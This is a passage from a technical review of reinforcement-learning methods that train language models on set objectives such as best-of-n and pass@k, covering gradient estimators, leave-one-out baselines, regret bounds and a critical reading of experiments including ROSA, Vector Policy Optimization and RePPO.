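If the number of draws isn't fixed, the best number depends on how much each draw adds to the best achievable score and on the penalty for making it. The gain doesn't always shrink with each draw. In the running example, the second draw adds 0.0625, the third 0.087, the fourth 0.049 and the fifth 0.025. Suppose each draw after the first carries a penalty of 0.07. Adding only a second draw isn't worthwhile, but adding a second and a third is, because together they add 0.15 and their penalties total 0.14. A designer who compares only one draw with two would therefore stop too soon.

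When all the reward functions are equally likely, the best policy is the same for every n of at least 2, so the designer can choose n to make training easier. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest looking at how sharply the objective curves at its peak. If the peak is flat, quite different policies score almost the same, so training gets little signal about which is better.

For m equally likely one-hot reward functions, differentiating the objective twice with respect to one action's probability gives a curvature of size

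(n(n − 1)/m)(1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻².

With two reward functions, this is 1 at n = 2, 1.5 at n = 4, 0.44 at n = 8 and 0.007 at n = 16. Suppose a policy takes A 70% of the time instead of the optimal 50%. The error lowers the score by 0.04 with two draws and by 0.06 with four, but by less than 0.002 with sixteen, because sixteen draws nearly always include both actions.

In Lemma 3.3, GX-Chen and colleagues omit the factor 1/m from the curvature, although the objective in their proof contains it. The factor doesn't depend on n, so the omission doesn't affect their advice on set size. The curvature rises up to n = 2m − 1, has the same value at 2m and falls after that, which is consistent with their recommended range from 2 to just below 2m. The omission does matter when m changes, because the printed formula gives a curvature of 2 at n = 2 for any number of reward functions, whereas the correct value is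 2/m. With ten reward functions, the correct curvature is 0.2 at n = 2 and 5.7 at n = 20. Two draws are therefore enough to define the right optimum, but with many reward functions the objective is rather flat around it.

A larger set also reduces the penalty for bad actions. When A and B are equally likely to be right, the earlier policy that takes each of them 25% of the time and a useless action the other 50% scores 0.44 with two draws, well below the best possible 0.75. With sixteen draws it scores 0.99, so dropping the useless action would gain almost nothing. GX-Chen and colleagues plot the objective along a line from useless policies to the best one and find that it also flattens early when n is much larger than m.

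When the probabilities are unequal, changing n changes both the curvature and the optimum. In the running example, the average curvature for A and B is 1 at n = 2, 1.30 at n = 3, 1.28 at n = 4 and 1.06 at n = 5. These differences are small, so there is little reason to train for a different number of draws than the selector will receive.

### Updating beliefs after each action

So far the reward distribution has stayed fixed, but Tong and colleagues study a learner that updates its beliefs after each reward and then recalculates its best policy. The learner simulates n draws before each real action. There is no selector, and n only controls how much the learner explores. The measure of success is regret, the total reward lost by not taking the best arm from the start.

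Their first theorem bounds expected regret over T rounds. For any fixed n of at least 2, regret grows no faster than √((n − 1)KT log T), where K is the number of arms, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and that the learner tries every arm once at the start and finds the exact optimum in every round. The bound also contains a factor of about 1/ε³, where ε is at most a fifth of the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. For a gap of 0.1 this factor is at least 125,000, so the theorem guarantees low average regret in the long run but is of little use for predicting regret over a few thousand rounds.

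A second theorem gives a much slower rate if no two arms have the same average reward. Let Δⱼ be the gap between the best arm and arm j. In the long run, regret is then at most

2(n − 1) · log T · Σ 1/Δⱼ.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no method that performs well on every such problem can have regret below 2 · log T · Σ 1/Δⱼ in the long run. At n = 2 the upper bound on regret equals this lower bound, so two imagined draws are asymptotically optimal. For larger n the upper bound is higher, but the theorem doesn't show whether the actual regret is too.

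The simulations suggest that it does. Tong and colleagues used 16 arms with average rewards spaced 0.1 apart and ran each method 100 times for 100 million rounds. After 20,000 rounds, n = 3 had the lowest average regret and n = 2 was close to Thompson sampling. Near the end, regret grew about as fast for n = 2 as for Thompson sampling, faster for n = 3, and faster still for n = 4. On 1,000 random problems of 20,000 rounds each, n = 2 and n = 3 did about as well as Thompson sampling. These comparisons used an approximate optimiser, so they don't test the theorems exactly.

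Nishimori and colleagues had earlier found similar results over 1,000 rounds with ten arms. Sets of two and three performed comparably to Thompson sampling and to UCB, a standard method that favours arms with few trials. A rule that chose arms in proportion to the exponential of their estimated averages, ignoring how uncertain each estimate was, had higher regret, especially when rewards were normally distributed.

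The method's main weakness is that it recovers slowly from bad luck. If the best arm happens to give poor rewards at first, the learner rarely takes it again, so the low estimate persists. Near-ties among the other arms make this worse. When two arms are equally good, the marginal improvement each offers over the other shrinks only slowly as data come in, so both keep their share of the probability. If one is clearly better, the improvement the other offers over it shrinks exponentially, and even a small possible improvement from the underestimated arm soon becomes large by comparison.

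Tong and colleagues tested this with three arms. The best arm had a true average of 1.5 but a starting estimate of 0.8, and the second had a true average of 1. Over 10,000 runs for each setting, the learner took longest to return to the best arm when the third arm was exactly as good as the second, and it returned sooner as the gap between those two arms grew.

In another test, Tong and colleagues made the best arm's first reward progressively worse. The average wait before the learner tried the arm again rose from tens of rounds, for a reward in the bottom 1% of its range, to millions, for one in the bottom 0.00001%. The wait grew roughly in proportion to how rare the bad start was. If it grew in exact proportion, the overall average wait would be infinite. They interpret their results as showing slightly slower growth, but the plotted values are close to that limit, and the proof of their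 second theorem is stronger evidence that the average is finite. Larger sets reduced the regret from such episodes in the 16-arm simulations, but did not always lower total regret.

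## Training a policy on a set objective

The formulas for the best policy require a list of all the actions, but nobody can list every answer a language model could write, so training uses samples instead. The model writes some answers, a program scores them, and a small change to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A set objective gives all n answers a single shared score, so the designer needs a rule for turning that score into a separate credit for each answer.

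### The gradient of a set's score

For a single action, the expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all actions y. Its gradient, meaning its slope with respect to each of the policy's parameters, is the sum of ∇π(y)R(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), we can write the gradient as an average over the actions that the policy takes:

E[R(Y) ∇log π(Y)].

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(Y) makes Y more likely. An ordinary policy-gradient update samples an action, observes its reward, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward.

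To extend this to sets, GX-Chen and colleagues borrow a step from Tang, Zheng and colleagues and treat the n draws as one large action, whose reward is the set's score. Because the draws are independent, the probability of the large action is π(Y₁) × … × π(Yₙ), and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The gradient is therefore

E[f(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ)) · (∇log π(Y₁) + … + ∇log π(Yₙ))],

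where the expectation also runs over the reward functions. The formula uses the value of f but not its slope, so f can be a maximum, a majority vote or any other rule that returns a number.

This estimate is right on average but noisy, because every draw receives the whole score as its credit, even a draw that contributed nothing. GX-Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting from each draw's credit a baseline computed from the other n − 1 draws. This doesn't change the estimate's average. With the other draws fixed, the baseline is a constant multiplying ∇log π(Yᵢ), and the average of ∇log π(Yᵢ) is the sum of ∇π(y) over all y, which is zero because the probabilities add to 1. A baseline that depended on draw i could change the average. Subtracting the score of the full set, for instance, would make every credit zero, and the policy would never change.

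Their baseline is the score of the set without draw i. The credit of draw i is then

f(all n draws) − f(the other n − 1 draws).

Under the maximum, this is the amount by which draw i beats the best of the others, or zero if it doesn't beat them.

We can check the result on the running example with two draws and a policy that takes A half the time. Let the policy have one parameter, the log-odds of A, so that ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With A right 75% of the time, the average update for each pair is:

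| Pair drawn | Probability | Update without baseline | Update with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B and B | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Both averages equal the true slope of the objective with respect to the log-odds, which is p(1 − p)(1.5 − 2p), or 0.125 at p = 0.5. The baseline cuts the variance between pairs to a ninth.

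### Why the one-action update is biased

Many training programs accept one reward per answer and apply the one-action update to each. We can leave such a program unchanged and give it rewards that depend on the other answers in the set. For example, the best answer could receive its own reward while the others get zero, with tied answers splitting the reward equally. These rewards add up to the set's score, so the program appears to maximise the best-of-n objective.

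The one-action update maximises something other than the set objective, because it multiplies ∇log π(Yᵢ) by only the reward assigned to draw i. The correct gradient uses the total reward assigned to all the draws, since taking Yᵢ more often also changes what the other draws receive. For two draws in the running example, the correct slope is proportional to 1.5 − 2p, which is zero at the optimum, p = 0.75. The average one-action update is proportional to 1.25 − p, which is positive for every p, so training ends with a policy that always takes A. The policy stops hedging because a second copy of A receives half the reward when A is right, although it adds nothing to the set's value.

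GX-Chen and colleagues find this bias in methods that multiply each answer's reward by its distance from the other answers. Hamid and colleagues explain in their note on set reinforcement learning that such methods treat the other answers as constants, although the same policy produced them. Suppose a policy draws two actions, choosing A with probability p each time. A is the only good action, and a draw of A gets a reward of 1 if the other draw differs. The average reward per draw is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, but the one-action update uses a slope of 1 − p and pushes p towards 1. The bias happens to produce the more accurate policy here, but a designer who relies on it can't use the stated objective to predict what training will produce.

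### One update for four draws

Suppose that a policy draws A, A, B and C, and that the reward functions for A and B have weights 0.75 and 0.25. Nothing rewards C. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues, ROSA, makes the update in these steps:

1. Score every draw under every reward function.
2. For each reward function, compute each draw's credit, which is the set's score minus its score without that draw.
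3. Average the credits over the reward functions, using their weights.
4. Multiply each draw's credit by its ∇log π, add up the results, and change the parameters in that direction.

Step 2 has to come before step 3, because averaging the rewards first would leave a single reward function and no reason to hedge.

Under the maximum, the set scores 1 when A is right, and it still scores 1 if we remove either copy of A, so no draw gets credit. When B is right, removing B lowers the score from 1 to 0, so B's credit is 1, or 0.25 after weighting.

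The softmax takes more arithmetic. When B is right, the set scores 0.475 with B and 0 without it. When A is right, B is a wrong answer that dilutes the weighted average, and removing it would raise the score from 0.731 to 0.845. B's credit is therefore 0.25 × 0.475 − 0.75 × 0.114, or about 0.03. The same calculation for the other draws, and for the mean, gives:

| Set function | Each A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
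| Mean | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Softmax | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean discourages B, as ordinary training would. The other two encourage it, but the maximum gives a sparse signal because a draw gets credit only if it is the sole best draw under some reward function. In this update, C receives no penalty for being useless. If the policy gives each action a third of the probability, raising B's probability lowers A's and C's equally. Other sets correct this on average, because a set with only one A gives that A a credit of 0.75.

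Sparse signals can also stall learning. With one reward function and eight draws that each succeed with probability p, the maximum gives credit only if exactly one draw succeeds. This happens in 38% of sets at p = 0.1, in 3% at p = 0.5 and in fewer than one in a million at p = 0.9. Some slowing is appropriate, since a policy that already succeeds has little room to improve, but the signal can also fade while the policy is still unbalanced. For example, if A and B are equally likely to be right, a policy that takes A 70% of the time and draws sixteen actions gets a signal from only about 2% of its sets.

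GX-Chen and colleagues suggest the softmax partly because it gives every draw in the example a nonzero credit. Changing its temperature moves the signal between that of the mean, which stays constant as the policy improves, and that of the maximum. With unequal weights, however, the softmax also changes the policy that training aims for. If every draw fails under every reward function, all three set functions give zero credit, so the policy learns nothing from that set.

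### Reusing a pool of samples

A set of four answers gives one noisy estimate. If the model writes sixteen answers, we can score all 1,820 sets of four that they contain, rather than dividing them into four separate sets. Each set consists of four independent draws, so averaging over all of them keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it less noisy.

Computing the credits for the maximum doesn't require listing the sets. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* sorts the N rewards in the pool from lowest to highest and counts how many sets of size n have the i-th reward as their best. The other n − 1 members must come from the i − 1 rewards below it, so the count is the number of ways to choose n − 1 items from i − 1. After sorting, a single pass through the pool gives the credits of all the answers. Because n affects only the counting, a designer can change the set size during training, for example by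 lowering it gradually, without changing how many answers the model writes.

For right-or-wrong rewards, a right answer's unadjusted credit is n/N. A wrong answer's is n/N times the share of its sets that contain a right answer. In a pool of eight with two right answers and sets of four, a right answer gets 0.5 and a wrong one gets 0.36. With five right answers, every set of four contains at least one, so all eight answers get 0.5. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* describes the credit for wrong answers as encouragement to explore, but a wrong answer never raises a set's score and gets credit only because some of its sets also contain right answers.

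A baseline can remove this borrowed credit, but choosing one for a pool takes care. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* offers several baselines, and its experiments focus on one that compares each set with the same set minus the answer being credited. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that the resulting credits are never negative. The gradient is unbiased, but each sampled answer is either made more likely or left alone, which adds noise.

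The usual remedy, subtracting the average credit of the other answers, introduces bias here. The credit of answer j depends on how j compares with the rest of the pool, which includes answer i, so the baseline for i would depend on i. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recompute the other credits from a pool without i before averaging them, and call this a leave-two-out baseline. They prove that it leads to a simple rule. The credit of an answer is

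the average score of the sets that contain it − the average score of the sets that don't.

Under this rule the credits in a pool always add up to exactly zero. For the pool A, A, B, C and sets of two, with the weights 0.75 and 0.25 as before, the results are:

| Credit | Each A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set minus the same set without the answer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sets with the answer minus sets without it | 0.17 | 0 | −0.33 |

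C now gets a clear penalty. The rule needs a pool larger than the set, since otherwise every set would include the answer. Takashiro and colleagues compute the rule in time proportional to N², which is slower than sorting but negligible compared with generating the answers.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) starts from the average score of the sets that contain an answer, and also derives an estimate for answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote. Takashiro and colleagues show that subtracting the pool's mean from its credits gives the same direction as their own rule, with a different step size. These methods therefore differ mostly in whether they centre the credits on zero and how they scale them.

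### Whether leaving one answer out is legitimate

Orney and colleagues use the same idea for any set function that ignores the order of the answers. They form some or all of the possible sets from N answers, score each set, and subtract the average score from each. An answer's credit, which they call its marginal set advantage, is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it. Their polychromic score also requires grouping the answers by strategy, but one grouping of the whole pool works for every set.

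Orney and colleagues reject leave-one-out baselines because they think all members of a set should share one learning signal. Their objection is about how they define the framework, not whether the gradient is correct. In the proof by GX-Chen and colleagues, each draw's baseline can depend on the other draws in any way.

In practice, the two approaches give the same update when the program scores every possible set. A fraction n/N of the sets contain a given answer, so the average over all sets is n/N times the average with the answer plus 1 − n/N times the average without it. Subtracting that from the average with the answer leaves

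(1 − n/N) × (average with the answer − average without it).

This is Takashiro and colleagues' rule multiplied by a constant, which is one half for sets of two from a pool of four.

*SPIRAL* scores a set of traces by the final answer that the model writes from them. Hamid and colleagues argue that leave-one-out credit doesn't carry over directly, because the final answer may combine ideas from several traces. Scoring the set without one trace would require the model to write new final answers from the remaining traces, whereas a maximum can be recomputed from rewards that are already known.

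Hamid and colleagues therefore sample only some of the possible sets. The model writes several final answers from each set, and the set's score is their average reward. Each trace gets the marginal credit just described, and each final answer gets its reward minus the average for its set. The model thus learns both to produce useful traces and to combine them.

The order of the traces can also matter, because language models may favour text that comes earlier or later in a prompt. Hamid and colleagues sample unordered sets in their own training, which assumes that order doesn't matter. They prove that the estimate stays unbiased, up to scale, if the program samples from all ordered selections instead.

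### Several answers in one output

In Vector Policy Optimization, the model writes each set as a single output, a chain of m answers separated by markers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used three answers per chain. Each chain is scored by its best answer under each of several random weightings, and its reward is the average of those scores. The model produces a group of chains for each prompt, and the same weightings apply to all of them, so no chain scores higher merely because its weightings were more favorable.

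The chain is now one action with one reward, so any ordinary policy-gradient method can train on it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use GRPO, a common method for language models that compares each output with the others for the same prompt. Every token, or short piece of text, in the chain receives the same credit, called the advantage.

For example, in a group of two chains scored on two reward components, the answers in one chain score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and all three answers in the other score (1, 0). Under uniform random weights, the varied chain averages 0.75 and the repetitive one 0.5. Relative to the group's mean, and before GRPO rescales the credits, the varied chain gets +0.125 and the repetitive one −0.125. Every answer receives its chain's credit, so the useless third answer in the varied chain is reinforced as much as the two good ones, and the first answer in the repetitive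 chain is penalized as much as its copies, although it is as good as any other answer in the group. Training separates the useful answers from the rest only by averaging over many chains.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this coarse credit as a disadvantage compared with independent draws. The credit becomes less precise as the chain gets longer, because more answers share a single number. However, the model can learn coordinated sets that independent draws can reach only by luck.

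The leave-one-out credit from independent draws would not fix this. If we remove the first answer, the score of the rest still depends on it, because the model generated the later answers with the first one in its context. That breaks the condition for an unbiased baseline. We could instead subtract the score of the preceding answers from the score of the full set, which is valid. In the varied chain, the credits would be 0.75 for the first answer, 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for the second and 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 for the third, which is useless. An earlier answer could still get credit for leading to a better one later. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do not use this method.

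### Tasks with many steps

When actions lead to new situations, drawing a set of actions at every step quickly becomes impossible. If two actions are drawn at each state, the tree of possible futures has more than a million branches after 20 steps. Hamid and colleagues treat drawing a set at every step as an ideal. Their practical algorithm, Poly-PPO, returns a simulator to selected states and runs the policy again from there. It applies the set objective at those states and ordinary training at most others. This works for games and other simulated tasks, but most real environments can't be reset to an earlier state.

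Nishimori and colleagues avoid repeated attempts by learning an action-value function, or Q-function, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the policy takes a given action in a given state and then continues as usual. The program can then judge a second attempt by looking up the estimate for another action instead of running the task again. The ReMax objective at a state is the highest estimate among n actions drawn from the policy, averaged over possible draws and over a distribution of Q-functions.

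Computing the gradient of a set objective requires only one real action. Nishimori and colleagues show that the gradient equals n times the average of the product of ∇log π(a) and the marginal improvement of action a over n − 1 other draws. They compute that improvement exactly by sorting the actions by value and calculating the probability that the other draws miss the best ones.

Suppose three actions have estimated values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy takes the middle action and receives a total reward, or return, of 0.8. The program replaces the estimate of 0.6 with 0.8, because otherwise the action would earn credit for improving on itself. The return then beats only the worst action, by 0.7, so the improvement over n − 1 other draws is

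0.7 × 0.2ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 0.14 for n = 2.

Nothing in this formula requires n to be a whole number. Nishimori and colleagues replace it with a positive real number m, so that a designer can choose a value between the ordinary objective at m = 1 and the best of two at m = 2. There is no such thing as a set of 1.2 actions, but the exponent is well defined. The program finally subtracts the average improvement that the Q-function predicts for the policy's actions, which gives these credits:

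| m | Improvement from the return | Predicted average | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.155 | −0.015 |

At m = 1, the credit is the return minus the policy's expected reward of 0.65, as in ordinary training. As m rises, a good but not outstanding return receives less credit, because another draw would probably have done as well.

The full algorithm, RePPO, uses this credit in PPO, a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. RePPO runs the policy, records the returns, computes the credits, updates the policy, and moves the Q-function towards the observed returns. The sorting requires a value for every action, so the method only works with small sets of discrete actions.

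RePPO also has no explicit reward distribution. Nishimori and colleagues say a designer could use an ensemble of Q-functions, but their version uses a single one and treats its changes during training as samples of uncertainty. Those changes also reflect the learning algorithm and the shifting data, so they need not match the learner's uncertainty. A value of m above 1 slows learning even when nothing is uncertain. If A is certainly right and the policy already takes it 90% of the time, the slope of the objective is 24% smaller at m = 1.2 than at m = 1, and 80% smaller at m = 2. A policy that stays random for longer under RePPO may therefore be converging slowly rather than hedging. Nishimori and colleagues accept that the behaviour they observed looks more like general randomness than a planned search for information.

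### What each method must generate and score

The methods differ in how much text or experience they need and in how often they call the reward function. In the table, N is the number of independent answers to a prompt.

| Method | What the policy generates | What needs scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | N answers | Each answer once |
| ROSA | N answers | Each answer under every sampled reward function |
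| Pass@k and max@k with a pool | N answers | Each answer once, then sorting |
| Poly-EPO | N answers | Each answer once, and one pass to group them by strategy |
| SPIRAL | N traces, plus several final answers for each sampled set | The final answers only |
| Vector Policy Optimization | A few long outputs with m answers each | Each answer on every component |
| RePPO | One action per step | The usual rewards, and an estimated value for every action |

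ROSA adds little computation if the reward functions are simple variations on one check, such as whether the answer is correct and falls within a given length range. It adds much more if each reward function is a separate language-model judge. Eight answers and eight judges require 64 judgements for every prompt. Sampling two judges per update reduces this to 16. The gradient is noisier but remains unbiased if each sampled judge scores all eight answers. Giving different answers to different judges would bring back the error of rewarding lucky copies.

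Most of the outputs SPIRAL generates are final answers. With eight traces, six sampled sets of four traces and four final answers per set, the model generates 8 + 24 = 32 outputs, and it must process four traces before generating each of the 24 final answers. Training on the best of four from the same eight traces would require no further outputs.

Vector Policy Optimization is harder to compare with ordinary training because each of its outputs is a chain of several scored answers. Eight chains of three answers contain 24 scored answers, so Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also ran ordinary training with 24 separate outputs per prompt. Ordinary training then used about three times as much computation, because each separate output contains its own reasoning, while the answers in a chain share theirs.

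## Measuring the result, and what the experiments found

Training on a set objective should help most when a selector can choose among several answers, and it may hurt when the system gives only one. Because a single accuracy figure can't show both effects, an evaluation should report the average reward of one attempt, the best reward among k attempts for several values of k, and the success rate under each reward function. It should also report these figures for the model before training, because with enough attempts that model sometimes does best.

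### Estimating success over several attempts

Suppose a model writes N answers to a problem and c of them are correct. The standard estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one correct answer:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 3, there are 120 possible sets, and 56 of them contain no correct answer. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)³ gives only 0.488. This shortcut is too low on average because the formula is concave in p, so underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating it raises the result.

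For graded rewards, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compute best@k by averaging the highest score in each possible set of k answers. For example, four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 form six pairs. The highest score is 0.9 in three pairs, 0.6 in two and 0.5 in one, so best@2 is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.5)/6 = 0.733. When every score is 0 or 1, best@k gives the same result as the pass@k formula.

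Both estimates get noisier as k approaches N, and at k = N each problem contributes only one set. Both also assume a perfect selector, since the evaluator picks the best answer using the true scores. A designer whose selector makes mistakes should also report the score of the answers it picks.

Mixing answers from different sets can underrate a model that coordinates the answers within each set. Suppose a model in the running example always writes the pair {A, B}. Fifteen such pairs give a pool of 15 As and 15 Bs. If the evaluator draws two answers at random, they differ only 52% of the time and the average score is 0.76, although every pair the model wrote scores 1. The main tables by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues mix answers from different chains in this way, so they understate how well Vector Policy Optimization, the method being tested, does with a few attempts. In a maze task, the table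 shows training on the best of k independent answers ahead at k = 3, but Vector Policy Optimization is ahead when the evaluation keeps chains whole.

Reporting results separately for each reward function shows where hedging helps. Always taking A succeeds 100% of the time when A is right and 0% when B is right, while two draws from the 0.75/0.25 policy succeed 94% and 44% of the time. The average success rates, 75% and 81%, hide most of this difference.

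### Tests with several known reward functions

GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA in four settings. They present the results as graphs without tables, so only approximate comparisons are possible.

The simplest test used the opposed preferences mentioned earlier. A small network, trained from scratch, read three integers and wrote five more. One reward function gave +1 if all five had the same parity as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five had the opposite parity, and 0 if they were mixed. The other function reversed the signs. Ordinary training made no progress, even with a diversity bonus, and its pass@k curve matched that of the untrained network. With ROSA, about half of the single answers met either preference, and with more samples the network satisfied both. Any method that averages the rewards first must fail here, so the test provides little evidence about less extreme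 disagreements.

The second test used Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, and 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. It used the four ranges of answer length described earlier: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, and 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with about the same overall pass@k.

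Answers that differ in length may still use the same method. GX-Chen and colleagues print two of the trained model's answers to one arithmetic question, one 196 characters long and the other 4,245. The long answer repeats the same two-step calculation several times and pads it with general remarks about complex numbers. It satisfies the reward function, but a reader who wanted a fuller explanation would gain little from it.

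The third test had six reward functions with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Each rewarded actions close to its own curve. Ordinary training with a small entropy bonus settled on the functions with the most weight, and a large bonus also spread probability over actions that no function rewarded. ROSA covered all the curves. It is hard to tell from a graph whether the coverage was exactly proportional to the weights, because the formula for one-hot rewards predicts shares close to the weights where the curves are far apart. For eight draws, it gives about 25%, 20% and 12% for weights of 30%, 20% and 10%. Checking the formula would require a table of the trained policy's probabilities, or weights that differ much more.

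### Eight judges, some of them wrong

The fourth test comes closest to the problem of unreliable reward models. GX-Chen and colleagues gave every MATH problem a panel of eight judges, each of which accepted only answers that matched its own target. In separate runs, six, three or one of the judges had the correct target, and the model could not identify which. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training and two pessimistic methods. One pessimistic method used the lowest of the eight rewards, and the other used their average minus their standard deviation.

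The pessimistic methods had little chance in this design. If the wrong judges all reject the right answer, it receives the following rewards:

| Correct judges | Average | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.21 | 0 |

An answer that every judge rejects gets 0 in all three columns. Using the lowest reward therefore never gives the right answer an advantage. Subtracting the standard deviation scores the right answer below one that every judge rejects, unless more than half of the judges accept the right answer. ROSA's lead over these methods is weak evidence against using pessimism with better judges.

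ROSA's lead over ordinary training is more informative, but it may have little to do with hedging. Suppose six judges reward the right answer and the other two each reward a different wrong answer. If a model could memorise every target, ordinary training would lead it to always give the right answer. The best policy under ROSA with eight draws would give the right answer only 44% of the time and one of the two wrong answers otherwise. Hedging between judges would therefore make ROSA worse here. A more likely explanation for its lead is that the wrong targets follow no pattern that a model could apply to new problems, so the test measures how well each method learns from noisy labels.

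GX-Chen and colleagues also took a model trained with ROSA and these judges and tested it, without further training, on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. Its pass@k was higher than that of the models trained with other methods. No comparison run was trained on the best of several answers under the averaged reward, so the experiments don't show whether the gain came from scoring sets or from keeping the judges separate.

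### Chains of answers on language tasks

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report more numbers and controls for Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), in which the model writes three answers in one chain. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks. In MuSiQue, the model must cite paragraphs and answer a question that combines several facts. In Maze, it must collect gold and diamonds on the way to an exit. In EUREQA, it must identify a chain of five hidden people, places or things, and in ToolRL, it must call software tools correctly.

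The comparison methods include GRPO, the ordinary training method, and max@k, which trains on the best of several independent answers under one fixed weighting. Another method trains on single answers with a randomly weighted reward. The last, Multi-RLVR, trains on chains of three answers with a fixed weighting. The table shows the best of 30 answers, always scored with the fixed weighting GRPO trained on.

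| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Random weights, single answers | Max@k | Chains, fixed weighting | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.633 | 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.436 | 0.593 |
| EUREQA | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.907 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.952 |

VPO beats GRPO on all four tasks, but on Maze the untrained model reaches the highest score, 0.714. It scores only 0.341 for the best of three attempts, then draws level with VPO at about ten attempts and keeps improving. GRPO scores 0.432 for any number of attempts from 3 to 30, because its routes are nearly all equivalent. A designer who can easily check 30 routes would do better with the untrained model. A table of only the trained models would not show this.

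Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also measured how training changes the pool of candidate answers on MuSiQue. They counted two answers as distinct if their reward components differed, and an answer as competent if it earned at least half the maximum score. Out of 30 answers, the untrained model gave an average of 4.04 distinct ones, of which 0.88 were competent. GRPO gave 1.33 distinct answers, of which 1.09 were competent. VPO gave 3.33 distinct answers, of which 2.44 were competent, so it kept most of the untrained model's variety and a much larger share of its distinct answers were competent.

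### Random rewards or set scoring

The results agree with the theory that random rewards alone don't produce hedging. Scoring single answers with a random weighting changed the score by 0.001 or less on three tasks and lowered it on ToolRL. Scoring sets with a fixed weighting helped much more. Max@k with a fixed weighting achieved about 70% of VPO's gain over GRPO on MuSiQue, 90% on Maze and all of it on ToolRL. On EUREQA, it achieved almost none of the gain, but chains with a fixed weighting achieved about 70%.

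The source of the rest of VPO's gain is less clear. VPO differs from max@k in writing answers in a chain and randomising the weights. It differs from Multi-RLVR in randomising the weights and in scoring a chain by its best answer instead of the sum of its answers' scores. Two further runs would separate these effects. One would use chains scored by their best answer under fixed weights. The other would use independent answers scored by their best under random weights, which is ROSA with the maximum, applied to the same tasks.

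Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a model on Maze with the target reward weights written in the prompt. The model produced the same routes whatever the weights were. Its best-of-three score was 0.205, compared with 0.512 for VPO.

VPO also depends on averaging over enough weightings in each update. With 4, 16 or 100 weightings, its best-of-30 score on MuSiQue was about 0.86, but with a single weighting it fell to 0.688. One random weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the same objective, so the drop in score probably comes from noise in training.

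### Extra computation and chance

Training on more scores may explain part of VPO's advantage. In the earlier comparison that gave GRPO as many scored answers per prompt as VPO, GRPO's best-of-three score on MuSiQue rose from 0.741 to 0.763, still below VPO's 0.779.

The remaining gap of 0.016 is too small to settle the question, because each figure comes from one training run and results vary by more than that between runs. VPO's best-of-three score on MuSiQue was 0.742, 0.764 and 0.779 in three runs with the same settings. The evidence is firmer for larger sets. The best of 30 was 0.832 for VPO and 0.728 for GRPO in one pair of runs, and 0.847 and 0.767 in another.

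Raising the GRPO model's sampling temperature, which makes its word choices more random, didn't close that gap either. On MuSiQue, it improved GRPO's best-of-30 score from 0.767 to 0.788, but VPO scored at least 0.847 at every temperature. On EUREQA, however, the gap shrank from 0.034 to 0.014. Since changing the temperature requires no training, any evaluation of a method for diversity should include this comparison.

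Two methods can produce the same number of answers but use different amounts of computation when the model is in use. On MuSiQue, VPO's ten chains could use at most 10,240 tokens and GRPO's 30 separate answers could use 15,360, so the limits favoured GRPO. On EUREQA, the limits favoured VPO, with 20,480 tokens for the chains and 15,360 for the separate answers. VPO's lead there, 0.279 to 0.236, could partly come from having more tokens to reason with.

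### Code and nearly collinear rewards

The largest test by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that adds new problems over time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 problems and tested it on 279 newer ones. GRPO solved more problems with one attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. When chains were kept whole and programs could earn partial credit for the tests they passed, VPO was ahead at every set size. The paper shows these results only as curves.

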